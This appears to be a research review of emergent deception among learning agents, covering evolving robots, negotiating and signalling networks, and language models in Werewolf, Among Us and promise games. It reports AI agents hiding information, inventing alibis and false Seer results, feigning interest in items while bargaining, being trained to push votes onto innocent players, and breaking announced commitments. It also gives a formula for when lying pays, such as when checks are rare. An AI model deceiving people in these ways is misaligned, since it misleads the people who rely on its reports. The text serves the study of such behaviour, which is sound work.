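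The unrelated robots that competed as individuals tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, the robots still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this response evolved early, when robots were still flashing at random. Because robots gathered at the food, most of the light came from there, so approaching light helped robots find food. Robots could then draw competitors away from the food by lighting up elsewhere.

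#### Going dark near the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tracked signalling over generations in unrelated robots selected as individuals. When the robots were forced to flash at random, they evolved to approach blue light. When the flashing could evolve, the light carried more and more information about the food's location until generation 16, as the robots got better at finding food. The robots then evolved to light up less, especially near the food, and within about 30 generations the light had lost most of its information.

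The light never stopped carrying some information about where the food was. As it became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up near the food became less of a disadvantage. Selection against robots that did so became too weak to eliminate them, since mutation kept producing more. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold reduced the light that each robot emitted near the food, but more robots then gathered there, and the total information stayed about the same.

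A robot that turns off its light at the food hides information, while one that lights up elsewhere misleads any other robot that approaches, even if blue light still points towards the food on average. The two behaviours can evolve together and are hard to tell apart from the robots' lights alone.

#### Relatedness by degrees

A third experiment offers a way to separate them. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) always selected the best individuals but varied how many robots in each group of eight were clones. The chance that a signaller and a receiver were clones was 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1. Suppose that a robot that lights up at the food loses 10 points through crowding, while the others gain 20 points in total. Signalling benefits the robot's genes if more than half of those 20 points go to clones, so it does at 0.54 but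 not at 0.25. These numbers are invented, but they show how changing relatedness can change how much interest the robots have in common.

In the experiment, the lights became more reliable and the robots performed better as relatedness increased. Performance showed no such trend among robots that couldn't see blue light, which suggests that signalling caused the improvement. Groups that signalled more often performed worse when the robots were unrelated, but much better when they were clones.

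Unrelated robots that could see the blue light also did worse than unrelated robots that couldn't. If the signallers had only hidden the food, seeing the light should have made little difference. Their worse performance suggests that some lights actively misled the robots that followed them, although the researchers attribute it only to the suppression of useful information.

### A negotiator that goes silent

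*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) studied the question with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Two agents divided a pool of three kinds of item, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own private value for every kind. They took turns proposing a division. If one agent accepted the other's proposal, each earned the value of its share. If they ran out of turns, both earned nothing.

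Cao and colleagues could hide the proposals, so that an agent had to accept or refuse an offer without seeing it. They could also give the agents a cheap-talk channel for sending strings of symbols. Agents that shared one reward learned to use the symbols, but agents with separate rewards did not use them effectively. The researchers suggested that the game was too competitive or that the agents needed to meet repeatedly.

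When Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate rewards, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, with or without the symbols. In the original study, the split had been fairly even but unstable when agents had the symbols. Noukhovitch and colleagues worked with the original researchers for weeks but could not resolve the discrepancy.

When agents leave a channel unused, they may have failed to invent a code, or one of them may have done better without one. To distinguish these explanations, Noukhovitch and colleagues also ran a version in which each agent chose which parts of its proposals to reveal. The first mover hid every part. Difficulty in learning a language can't explain this, because revealing everything would have communicated its proposal perfectly, and the second mover did reveal much of its own. The first mover earned less when both agents could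 see the proposals, so it had an incentive to hide its own. It couldn't lie, because the channel could only show or conceal a real proposal.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then removed the first mover's advantage. In the original game, the second mover too easily learned to accept any offer. In the new version, the negotiation ended only when an agent repeated the other's last proposal, which is hard to do without seeing that proposal. The agents' private values were the same kind as before. Both agents did badly without communication and earned more when they could exchange symbols. This experiment changed the rules rather than the rewards alone, but it shows that agents with separate rewards can learn to use the channel when both can gain from it.

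### Seven levels of conflict on a circle

Noukhovitch and colleagues built a game with a simple setting for how much the agents' interests conflict, which the negotiation game lacks. The sender sees its own target, a random point on a circle. The receiver's target lies b degrees further round, where b is the setting. The receiver sees only the sender's message and then picks a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

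When the bias b is 0, the two targets coincide and the agents have the same loss. When b is 180 degrees, the targets are on opposite sides of the circle, so the two losses always add up to 180 degrees and the game is constant-sum. If the messages carry no information, each agent's average loss is 90 degrees whatever the bias, because the receiver's point is no more likely to be near a target than far from it.

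The table shows this baseline next to two informative outcomes. In one, the receiver works out its own target exactly, and in the other, it picks the point halfway between the two targets.

| Bias b | Each agent's loss without information | Sender's loss if the receiver hits its own target | Each agent's loss at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | 0° | 0° |
| 30° | 90° | 30° | 15° |
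| 60° | 90° | 60° | 30° |
| 90° | 90° | 90° | 45° |
| 120° | 90° | 120° | 60° |
| 150° | 90° | 150° | 75° |
| 180° | 90° | 180° | 90° |

At angles up to 90 degrees, a sender does no worse by revealing everything than by revealing nothing. At larger angles, revealing everything leaves the sender worse off unless the receiver compromises, and a receiver that cares only about its own loss has no reason to do so.

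Noukhovitch and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks at all seven levels. The sender chose from a vocabulary of 64 to 256 symbols, and each network learned to reduce its own loss. For each bias, the researchers tried 100 combinations of training settings, ran each with five random starts, and reported results from the combination with the lowest total loss. The results therefore show what learners can achieve under favourable settings rather than how they typically perform.

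The lowest total loss rose steadily with the bias. From about 120 degrees, communication became erratic and negligible, and at 180 degrees the messages carried no information after some early instability. The agents were not perfect even at b = 0, where their interests did not conflict, so some of the loss at higher biases must also come from the limits of the training method rather than from the conflict.

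The agents generally didn't settle on a fixed code, which the shape of the game helps to explain. In Crawford and Sobel's game on a line, a stable code divides the states into intervals, each 4b longer than the one before. On a circle, the intervals lead back to the first one, which would have to be longer than itself. So for any bias b above zero, a code that gives each message its own arc can't be an equilibrium. The agents still exchanged useful information while their codes changed.

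#### Senders that couldn't hide

When the sender transmitted a number instead of a symbol, its network produced an average and a variance, and the message was a random draw from the corresponding bell curve. Judged by total loss, these agents communicated better than the ones with symbols. But in the best runs with biases of 120 and 150 degrees, the receiver almost always found its own target and the sender lost nearly the full bias. The sender would have lost only 90 degrees if it had sent noise.

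Noukhovitch and colleagues also had the network learn the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself. With this small change, receivers exploited senders much less often, and the two agents split the losses fairly evenly even at 120 degrees. The original senders were probably exploited because they had failed to learn how to protect themselves, not simply because numbers are harder to disguise than symbols. The change also improved overall performance at 120 and 150 degrees, so the point at which communication breaks down seems to depend on the channel and the training method as well as on the bias.

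### Learners that settle and learners that cycle

Two later studies used Crawford and Sobel's own game, in which the receiver wants its action to equal the state x and the sender wants x + b. Their results seem to contradict each other, because the agents in one study settled into the equilibria that theory predicts, while no equilibrium was stable in the other.

#### Two slow learners

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) used a version with six states (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) and six messages. The receiver's action could be any multiple of 0.1 up to 1. The sender kept an estimate of the reward from each message in each state, and the receiver kept an estimate for each action after each message. After every round, each agent moved the estimate it had just used 10% of the way towards the reward it had received. Both usually chose the option with the highest estimate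 but sometimes tried others, at a rate that fell towards zero.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. All converged, most to an equilibrium, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

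That limit follows from the last informative code to survive, which separates state 0 from the other five states. The receiver chooses 0 after the message for state 0 and 0.6, the average of the other states, after the other message. In state 0 the sender wants the receiver to choose b. Once b exceeds 0.3, it is closer to 0.6 than to 0, so the sender would no longer send the message for state 0.

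At low biases, the learners did worse than the best equilibrium. With states this far apart, complete honesty is an equilibrium for biases up to b = 0.1. But the agents reached it only when the bias was almost zero, and by about 0.05 they had dropped to a much coarser code. When the researchers made exploration fade more slowly, the results came closer to the best equilibrium.

Condorelli and Furlan also report a result they can't explain. When lower states were more likely than higher ones, the receiver ended up worse off than under babbling and the sender better off. The receiver could have avoided this loss by always choosing the same action, so this may be another case where a learner failed to protect itself. They suspect the receiver had several equally good actions to choose from.

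#### A fast receiver and a sender that keeps exploring

Calvano and colleagues studied a sender that learns in much the same way, with 21 states and 21 messages in their simulations. Their receiver, however, knows the sender's current policy in every round and immediately responds as well as it can, without trying to influence what the sender learns. The sender never completely stops exploring, and in the simulations it continued to pick a message at random about once every thousand rounds.

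They prove that under these conditions, once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states, the sender can't settle into any equilibrium, including babbling. In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, every run ended in a cycle. The sender used the same message for a group of the highest states. For lower states, its messages almost revealed the state, but their meanings kept changing.

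To see how such a cycle works, suppose b = 0.1 and each of the lower states has its own message. In state 0.3 the sender wants 0.4, so it learns to send the message for 0.4. The receiver now hears that message in two states and lowers its response to 0.35. In state 0.4 the sender wants 0.5, so it switches to a message that gets a higher response. In each state, the sender takes over messages from the states above, and it now sends the message it used in the lowest state only when exploring at random. That message is then equally likely in every state, so the receiver responds with the overall average, 0.5. The sender wants that response in state 0.4, so it starts using the abandoned message again near the middle of the range. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an "escalator".

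Both agents earned more on average during these cycles than in the best equilibrium. The sender always had a reason to inflate its messages, but it learned slowly, and the receiver adjusted to each change at once, so the receiver could work out the state fairly well at any moment. In an equilibrium, by contrast, the code must be coarse enough that the sender has no reason to inflate.

Many of these messages are false by the symbols' earlier meaning, but they don't mislead the receiver on average because it has already learned what they currently mean. Calvano and colleagues expect that a receiver slower than the sender would make the messages less informative, and perhaps lead to babbling, but they didn't test this.

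#### Why the results differ

The disagreement likely comes from how each receiver responds to messages that the sender has stopped using. The number of states doesn't explain it. In Condorelli and Furlan's game, half the distance between neighbouring states is 0.1, so Calvano and colleagues' result would rule out the equilibria that Condorelli and Furlan's agents reached between 0.1 and 0.3.

With Condorelli and Furlan's six states and b = 0.22, suppose that the sender uses one message in state 0 and another in all the other states. The receiver responds with 0 or 0.6. Four messages are unused. If the sender occasionally sends these at random, the receiver's best response to each is 0.5. In state 0.2 the sender's ideal response is 0.42, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.6, so it starts to use one of the spare messages. The receiver then lowers its response to that message to 0.2. This is close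 to the sender's ideal of 0.22 in state 0, so the sender switches to the same message there too and abandons the original code.

Condorelli and Furlan's receiver has to learn its response to each message from its own rewards. Once the sender stops using a message, the receiver gets no new experience with it, so its old response can persist. In their simulations with more messages than states, the receiver's responses to the spare messages gave the sender no reason to use them. As exploration fades, the agents also make fewer exploratory choices that could disrupt the code.

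The sender could instead use all its messages, with several meaning the same thing. This is also unstable if the receiver responds at once. If the sender uses one of these messages slightly more often in a low state, the receiver lowers its response to that message. The message then becomes more attractive in low states and less attractive in high ones, so the difference grows. When both agents learn slowly and stop exploring, they can settle before such differences become large.

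Neither study directly compares the two kinds of receiver, so this explanation remains an inference. One could test it by giving Condorelli and Furlan's sender a receiver that responds at once and, in a separate experiment, letting both of their agents keep exploring. Calvano and colleagues show that their receiver needn't know the sender's policy from the start, as long as it learns much faster than the sender.

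### Exaggeration without a conflict

Calvano and colleagues also ran their simulations with b = 0, where both agents want the action to equal the state. Babbling didn't last, because if the sender happened to use one message slightly more often in a certain state, the receiver moved its response towards that state, which made the message more rewarding there. But the sender's own exploration kept it from learning to be completely honest.

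Suppose the sender reports the state honestly 80% of the time and picks a message at random the other 20%. The receiver can't tell which messages are random, so after the message for state x its best response is

0.8x + 0.2 × 0.5.

If the state is 0.1, an honest message leads to 0.18. The message for state 0 leads to exactly 0.1, which is the best outcome for both agents. The sender therefore earns more by exaggerating how low the state is. For the same reason, it earns more in high states by exaggerating upwards.

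As the sender starts to use the most extreme messages for several states, the receiver responds to them even more cautiously, which encourages further exaggeration. Groups of states near 0 and 1 end up sharing messages. This code can itself be stable, so it may survive after exploration has almost stopped. In 1,000 runs that started from babbling and 1,000 that started from complete honesty, the agents gained between 98% and 99.7% of the benefit of full information.

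These losses are small, but an auditor who finds exaggerated messages should check how much the sender was exploring before inferring a conflict of interest. Aligned senders nearly always became fully honest when exploration faded very slowly. When the sender was biased, however, fading exploration more slowly eventually lowered its payoff, so a designer who doesn't know whether the agents' interests conflict can't choose one exploration schedule that suits both cases.

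### Competition between teams

Some studies that appear to test communication under competition put the sender and receiver on the same team. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020), Liang, Chen and colleagues had two such teams compete to solve a task. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that the teams weren't competing over the same reward and in practice helped each other develop communication.

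Even a real contest between teams wouldn't have put teammates in conflict. Suppose each member of a team receives the team's score minus the rival team's score. If an honest message raises the team's score from 0.5 to 1, the sender and the receiver both gain 0.5, whatever the rivals score. Teammates still have a common interest even though the game between the teams is zero-sum. Competition may give teammates a stronger reason to develop a good code, but it gives them a reason to disguise their messages only if the rivals can overhear.

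Noukhovitch and colleagues raise a similar problem with a 2018 study by Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, which reported that agents learned to communicate in both mixed and competitive settings. Opponents in that study shared network parameters, and the competitive task had a fully cooperative stage followed by a fully competitive one. In the competitive setting, the agents essentially learned not to communicate.

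## Which environments make deception pay

Teammates with a shared reward have no reason to mislead each other, but they may gain a lot by misleading agents outside the team. How much a sender can gain from deception depends on its environment as well as its rewards. A simple estimate shows which features of the environment matter.

### The expected gain from a lie

Let p be the probability that the sender knows something the receiver doesn't, and wants an action that the receiver wouldn't take if it knew. Let c be the probability that the receiver checks a false message and exposes it before acting. If the message escapes a check, it brings about the action the sender wants with probability r, and the sender gains g. An exposed sender loses the receiver's trust for the next n encounters, each of which would have earned an honest sender v. Compared with honest reporting, the expected gain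 from lying is

p × [(1 − c) × r × g − c × n × v].

| Feature of the environment | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The sender has private information | Without it, p is zero |
| The two agents want different actions in some states | The more common these states are, the higher p is |
| The receiver depends on the message | If it has other information, or its action matters little, r or g is low |
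| The receiver can rarely check what it hears | c is low |
| The receiver can't tell whose side the sender is on | It can't ignore only the opposed senders, so r stays high |
| The agents rarely meet again | n is low |

In the advice game with k = 1, an opposed sender can gain by lying if the receiver can't distinguish it from honest senders and therefore believes it. The sender has an incentive to lie about the 60% of offers that are Bad, so p is 0.6, while r and g are both 1. An honest sender averages 0.4 per offer, so v is 0.4. If the receiver checks a fifth of the messages, the gain is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.08n). This is 0.48 if the two never meet again (n = 0) and zero if they would have met ten more times (n = 10). If the receiver knew the sender was opposed, it would ignore the message and the sender would gain nothing.

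The estimate treats r as fixed, although receivers that learn how common lies are will believe fewer messages.

### Hidden-role games

In Werewolf, a party game also known as Mafia, a small group of players secretly works against the rest. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with two werewolves and six village players: four ordinary villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night the werewolves choose a player to kill, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day the survivors debate in public and then vote in secret, and a strict majority can expel a player. The village wins when both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win when as many werewolves as village players remain.

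Werewolf has all six features. The werewolves know who they are, and the village would expel them if it knew too. Villagers have little to go on except what others say, and they can't ignore everyone, because most of the speakers are on their side. A game also lasts only a few in-game days, so a werewolf has to stay credible only briefly.

Confessing is a losing move for a werewolf because the village players hold most of the votes. If the Doctor protects the wrong player on the first night, five village players and two werewolves vote the next day, and four votes are enough to expel someone. A werewolf that confesses and is believed can expect five votes against it. To expel a villager instead, the werewolves need two village players to vote with them. If the village expels one of its own on both of the first two days and the werewolves kill someone on both nights, the village shrinks from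 six players to two and the werewolves win.

Silence is less clearly a losing strategy, because the werewolves could win in four nights without speaking if the village never agreed on whom to expel. But a silent werewolf cannot defend itself when the Seer names it, and players in Fauchard and colleagues' games sometimes called out werewolves for being quiet. A werewolf therefore does best to talk as a villager would.

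The two werewolves win or lose together, so the game between them is common-interest, and each gains by informing the other accurately. Many versions let them confer at night. Fauchard and colleagues' version doesn't, so one werewolf chooses the victim alone, and the two can help each other only in public. In one game, a werewolf whose partner was about to be expelled tried to turn suspicion on a villager who had pushed hard for the vote. Such help is risky because villagers may connect a werewolf with the partner it defends.

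### What impostors say and do

*Among Us* works similarly, except that the majority, called crewmates, can also win by completing tasks around a map. Impostors kill crewmates when they can. When a player reports a body, everyone meets to talk and vote.

Milkowski and Weninger ran games with 11 combinations of crew size and number of impostors. They prompted each copy of Llama 3.2 with its role, its objective and the rules. Another language model, Gemini, then labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as vague or hedged, 2.2% as false and 0.7% as omissions. The rest were missing or impossible to classify.

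None of these types of deception predicted whether the impostors won. Vague statements were more common in games with more expulsions, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more expulsions probably have more meetings, and therefore more statements of every kind, so this correlation may partly reflect the length of the game.

Text-only games leave out most of what an impostor can do to mislead others. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-dimensional version built in Minecraft, in which models that process both text and images play characters that can move, kill and pretend to work. Each game had two impostors and six crewmates. The researchers identified 23 kinds of deceptive act and had a language model label them in 192 games. The table shows how often some of these acts occurred and how strongly the number of each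 in a game correlated with an impostor win.

| Deceptive act | Occurrences | Correlation with winning |
|---|---|---|
| Taking witnesses into account when killing | 618 | +0.43 |
| Fleeing after a kill | 352 | +0.41 |
| Deliberately not reporting a body | 187 | +0.27 |
| Turning another player's words against them | 286 | +0.21 |
| Answering suspicion with an accusation | 1,610 | +0.16 |
| Inventing an alibi | 692 | −0.02 |
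| Pretending to do a task | 2,194 | −0.07 |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that actions contributed more to winning than speech did. The correlations are weak evidence that deception itself helped, because impostors win mainly by killing, and one that kills more often has more chances to avoid witnesses and flee. The researchers acknowledge that some of these acts may simply be competent play.

Speech also mattered so little because of how the games ended. Crewmates won 105 of the 192 games, 98 by completing their tasks and only seven by voting out the impostors. Even a convincing lie in a meeting could rarely change the result, so g was low.

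In a second experiment, Ahn and colleagues had 12 models play against one another. The three most successful impostor models pretended to do tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful. In the first experiment, however, impostors pretended no more often in games they won than in games they lost. Pretending may be a sign of a capable model rather than a cause of winning, especially since the models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates.

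The two *Among Us* studies differ on how impostors mislead others when they speak. In Ahn and colleagues' 192 games, about 92% of the deceptive acts in speech involved a false claim, while Milkowski and Weninger found that almost none did. Ahn and colleagues used newer models, which may lie more readily. They also labelled speech differently, for example by counting accusations against innocent players as false claims and hedged speech as concealment.

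### One player with a different objective

Fauchard and colleagues changed one player's objective in Werewolf without changing its role or powers. The player's objective was to win with its team as usual, only to survive, or to make its own team lose. They tested four language models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective. When everyone had the usual objective, the village won about 71% of games.

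When one village player cared only about surviving, the village's win rate fell by about 14 percentage points on average, though most of the individual differences were not statistically significant because each combination had so few games. The win rate fell most when that player was the Doctor. With Llama 3.3, for example, the village won 67% of games when the Doctor had its usual objective, 40% when it cared only about surviving, and 30% when it wanted the village to lose.

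Much of this damage happened without any lies. Doctors with a survival objective protected themselves more often. With Qwen 3.5, they did so 38% of the time, compared with 6% under the usual objective. Village players with this survival objective also revealed less about their roles and what they had learned. This didn't significantly improve their chances of survival, perhaps because holding back can look suspicious.

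A Seer that wanted the village to lose reduced the village's win rate by as much as 57 points, more than any other role did. The Seer's power gives it private information that other players want and can't verify. This version of the game never reveals dead players' roles, so the village can't find out that a Seer has accused an innocent player. Milkowski and Weninger's version of *Among Us* announces whether each expelled player was an impostor, which would expose such a lie. Some hostile Seers gained the others' trust with true reports before inventing results.

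A werewolf that wants its own team to lose has a reason to reveal its role, and some did. But in three of the four models, the village won about as often as usual. The other werewolf was still trying to win, and villagers who expect werewolves to lie may not have believed the confession.

#### How little showed in public

Fauchard and colleagues converted each public statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and found that statements made under the three objectives overlapped heavily. Players trying to make their own team lose voted very differently from usual, but the votes were secret, and the other players voted against them about as often as before. The researchers also asked the other players twice a day whether anyone was secretly pursuing a different objective, and more than 90% of the time they said no.

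A Seer's false report sounds just like a true one, so comparing the statements' general meaning can't separate lies from honest reports, but checking each claim against the game's record could. Comparing general meaning did separate the players' private reasoning by objective, but this is less impressive than it seems because the reasoning often repeated the objective given in the prompt.

### Misleading an outsider through movement

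A team can mislead an opponent that knows which side each agent is on. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* with a task called physical deception. A team of agents moves around a flat space with as many landmarks as team members. The team knows which landmark is the target, but an adversary has to work this out by watching them. The team's reward rises as its nearest member gets closer to the target and falls as the adversary gets closer.

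A lone agent would give the target away by approaching it. With two agents and two landmarks, one agent can cover the target while the second covers the other landmark. The second agent's position doesn't lower the team's reward, which depends only on the agent nearest the target. The adversary sees both landmarks covered whichever one is the target, so the agents' movement hides the target but doesn't point to the wrong landmark. This is pooling, as when strong and weak armies both defend their positions.

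Lowe and colleagues compared two training methods. Under DDPG, a standard method, each agent learns from its own observations and actions. Under MADDPG, their new method, each agent also uses the other agents' observations and actions to estimate how good its own actions are, but only during training. The table gives the results for two agents and two landmarks.

| Team's training | Adversary's training | Team reached the target | Adversary reached the target |
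|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94% | 39% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92% | 16% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 69% | 59% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 75% | 39% |

An adversary that picked one of the two landmarks at random and always reached it would succeed half the time. The adversary trained with MADDPG succeeded more often than that against the DDPG team and less often against the MADDPG team. In the DDPG team, one agent typically went straight for the target and the adversary followed, while the other agent wandered off. Both teams had the same rewards and would have gained from covering both landmarks, but only the MADDPG team learned to do so reliably.

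Agents can also spread out for reasons other than deception. In another of Lowe and colleagues' tasks, agents spread out over all the landmarks, but they are rewarded for covering them and there is no adversary. One could test whether the spreading in the first task is deceptive by removing the penalty for the adversary's success and checking whether the agents still cover the empty landmark.

Lowe and colleagues also studied a team that has to communicate while an outsider listens. Alice sends Bob one of two possible messages, and both lose reward if the outsider, Eve, can reconstruct it. Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve doesn't have. When all three trained with MADDPG, Bob recovered 96.5% of the messages and Eve 52.1%, about what she could get by guessing. Alice and Bob withheld nearly all the information from Eve but didn't deceive her, since her beliefs were no less accurate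 than before.

### Feigned interest in bargaining

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each side had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. Some then practised against a fixed copy of the network trained only to imitate, with their score as the reward. The strongest version also simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing what to say.

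In one conversation, this version bargained with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the network, and the other items were worth nothing to it. It first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it said it needed the hats and offered the books as well. The person accepted and got 6 points, while the network got all 10.

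The network asked for the books without ever saying that it valued them. The request made giving them up look like a concession, and the person had no way to check whether it was one. The deception did not depend on hidden allegiance, since it was common knowledge that each side was trying to get as much as possible.

Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases like this and say the networks learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. But they don't report how often it happened, or whether networks trained only to imitate people did it less. To show that the reward taught the networks this tactic, one would have to compare how often networks trained with and without the reward asked for items that were worthless to them.

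Against the imitator, the strongest version averaged 8.3 points and its opponent 4.2. Against people, it reached agreement only 57% of the time, compared with 77% for the imitator, because people often preferred no deal to giving in. Counting failed negotiations, it averaged 4.6 points against people, slightly less than the imitator's 4.7, and its human partners averaged 4.2, compared with 5.8 for the imitator's partners. Hard bargaining therefore did not raise its score against people, although feigned interest was only one part of how it bargained.

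### Required and discovered deception

An impostor in *Among Us* has to hide its role to win, so a language model playing one has to deceive even if the prompt doesn't mention lying. Ahn and colleagues gave half of their impostor configurations only the rules and their role, and gave the other half deceptive tactics with worked examples. The win rates of the two groups didn't differ significantly.

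Such games can show what kinds of deception a model is capable of and whether other players notice, but not that the model would deceive anyone without being assigned a role that calls for it. Fauchard and colleagues' experiment shows a little more because it isolates the effect of changing one player's objective, but the new objective still came from the prompt.

#### Earlier reinforcement learners

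Reinforcement-learning researchers studied hidden-role games before language models could play them well. In *RLupus* (2021), one side in a game of Werewolf learned to communicate while the other followed fixed rules written by the researchers. The experiment could test whether communication helps a team coordinate, but not how lying and distrust develop together. This focus on coordination was common at the time. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) defines the field of emergent communication as learning to communicate to solve collaborative tasks.

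In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rewarded deception directly. In the main version of their game, four blue players try to rescue a general, one red player tries to find and kill the general, and one green player gathers wood. The blue players don't know who is red, and players communicate only through their actions.

The researchers gave some red players a bonus of −log ρ for each action, where ρ is the factor by which the action would change an observer's probability that the player is red. Suppose that probability starts at 1/6, and that a red player would take a certain action 60% of the time and any other player 12% of the time. Then

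ρ = 0.6 / (0.6 × 1/6 + 0.12 × 5/6) = 3.

The action would raise the observer's probability to 1/2, so the bonus is negative. An action that halved the probability would receive a positive bonus.

Red players trained with the bonus were better at deceiving others and also did better in the game. So the game's own rewards already favoured more deception than players learned when trained on those rewards alone. One likely reason they didn't learn it is that red's game reward came only at the end, while the bonus gave feedback on every action.

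#### What reward alone can teach

The team of agents trained by Lowe and colleagues received only a task reward and still learned to mislead others, which shows that deception can arise without anyone specifying it. The robots that lit up away from food are similar evidence. Such a result applies to the environment in which the agents trained, and it is most convincing when the behaviour disappears after the rewards change. If agents don't learn to deceive, that doesn't prove that deception wouldn't have increased their reward.

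Language models can also fail to learn to deceive when deception would help them win. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on several hidden-role games with a reward only for winning. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden evil team tries to sabotage missions, they trained four roles separately. Only the Assassin, an evil player that can win at the end by identifying a good player called Merlin, improved steadily. It learned to make brief, agreeable remarks and focus on the final guess, so saying little can work when a role doesn't depend on persuading others. The Minion, an evil player that relies more on persuasion and concealment, did not improve steadily.

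Zhang and colleagues then rewarded persuasion directly in One Night Werewolf, a short version of the game. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf does. It chose an innocent player to blame, and its reward increased the more the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. The share of votes for the Minion's target rose for all five models, by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B but only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. It also rose in all four separate training runs with Qwen2.5-7B.

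This reward is closer to Aitchison and colleagues' bonus than to a reward for winning, because a Minion can earn it only by getting the others to vote for the wrong player, though any way of doing so counts. Zhang and colleagues measured the votes but not whether the Minion's statements were true, so the models may have learned to lie more often or only to argue more persuasively.

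## Language model agents that announce one action and take another

In a promise game, unlike a hidden-role game, all the agents have the same role and know the payoffs. Each agent announces an action and then privately chooses what to do. Researchers can check whether the choice matches the announcement and, if it doesn't, calculate what the agent gained or lost by deviating.

### What breaking a promise is worth

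Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, calculate how much an agent could gain by breaking its promise if all the others kept theirs. Let a be the list of announced actions, and let a₋ᵢ be the same list without agent i's action. If everyone acts as announced, agent i earns uᵢ(a). Its gain from deviating is

max uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a),

where the maximum is over all the actions aᵢ′ that the agent could take. If the announced action is already its best one, the gain is zero.

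In a game called Public Goods, five players have 5 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The pool then grows by half, and the players divide it equally. If all five announce 5 tokens and keep their word, the pool grows from 25 to 37.5 and each player gets 7.5. If one player announces 5 tokens but gives nothing, it keeps its 5 and still gets a fifth of the pool, which is now 30, for a total of 11. That player gains 3.5 by breaking its word, while each of the others drops from 7.5 to 6.

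In Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own effort. If all five players announce 5 and keep their word, each earns 15 − 10 = 5. A player that drops to 4 earns 12 − 8 = 4, and one that drops to 0 earns nothing. No player can earn more by deviating, so the gain from deviating is zero.

In Weakest Link, a player can still gain by breaking its promise if the announcements differ. Suppose one player announces an effort of 5 and the lowest announcement is 3. The first player earns 9 − 10 = −1 by keeping its word and 9 − 6 = 3 by dropping to 3. Nobody else loses, because the lowest effort is 3 either way.

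### Promises the models did not make

Shi and colleagues tested nine language models on six games of this kind. They tested one model at a time, assigning the announcements and telling the model what it and the other players had "announced". They covered the possible combinations for groups of three, four and five players, asked each model five times, and used its most common answer.

On average, the models broke their assigned promises in 56.6% of cases. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also sorted the broken promises by their effects, assuming that the other players kept their word. The last column shows how often the models broke a promise in each way when they had the opportunity.

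| Class | Agent's payoff | Group's result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | Same or better | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Same or lower | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Same or lower | Same or worse | 19.3% |

The researchers measure the group's result differently in each game, for example by total contributions in Public Goods and by the lowest effort in Weakest Link. Giving nothing after announcing 5 tokens therefore counts as selfish, while dropping from 5 to 3 in the Weakest Link example counts as win-win.

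Breaking a promise can leave every player better off. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, three players fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. They announce catches of 2, 4 and 4, which would collapse the lake and leave everyone with nothing. If the first player takes only one fish, it earns 1 and the others earn 4 each.

Whether a broken promise is "win-win" depends on the others keeping theirs. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer earns 0, and the other players earn 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does. If two players announce that they will volunteer, either can drop out and gain 1 without hurting anyone, but if both drop out, everyone gets −5.

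#### How to read the overall rate

The rate of 56.6% is lower than the 66.7% average expected from an agent that completely ignored its assigned announcement. Three of the games have two possible actions and three have six. Since the researchers assigned each action equally often, such an agent's choice would differ from its announcement half the time in the two-action games and five sixths of the time in the others, even if it chose at random. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7%. Most of the other models had lower rates, so the assigned announcements seem to have influenced them somewhat.

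The overall rate of broken promises also doesn't track conflicts of interest. In groups of five, the nine models averaged 54% in Public Goods, where every profitable deviation hurts the group, and 60% in Weakest Link, where nearly all the broken promises were win-win. The Weakest Link rate was high because most assigned efforts didn't match the lowest effort the others announced.

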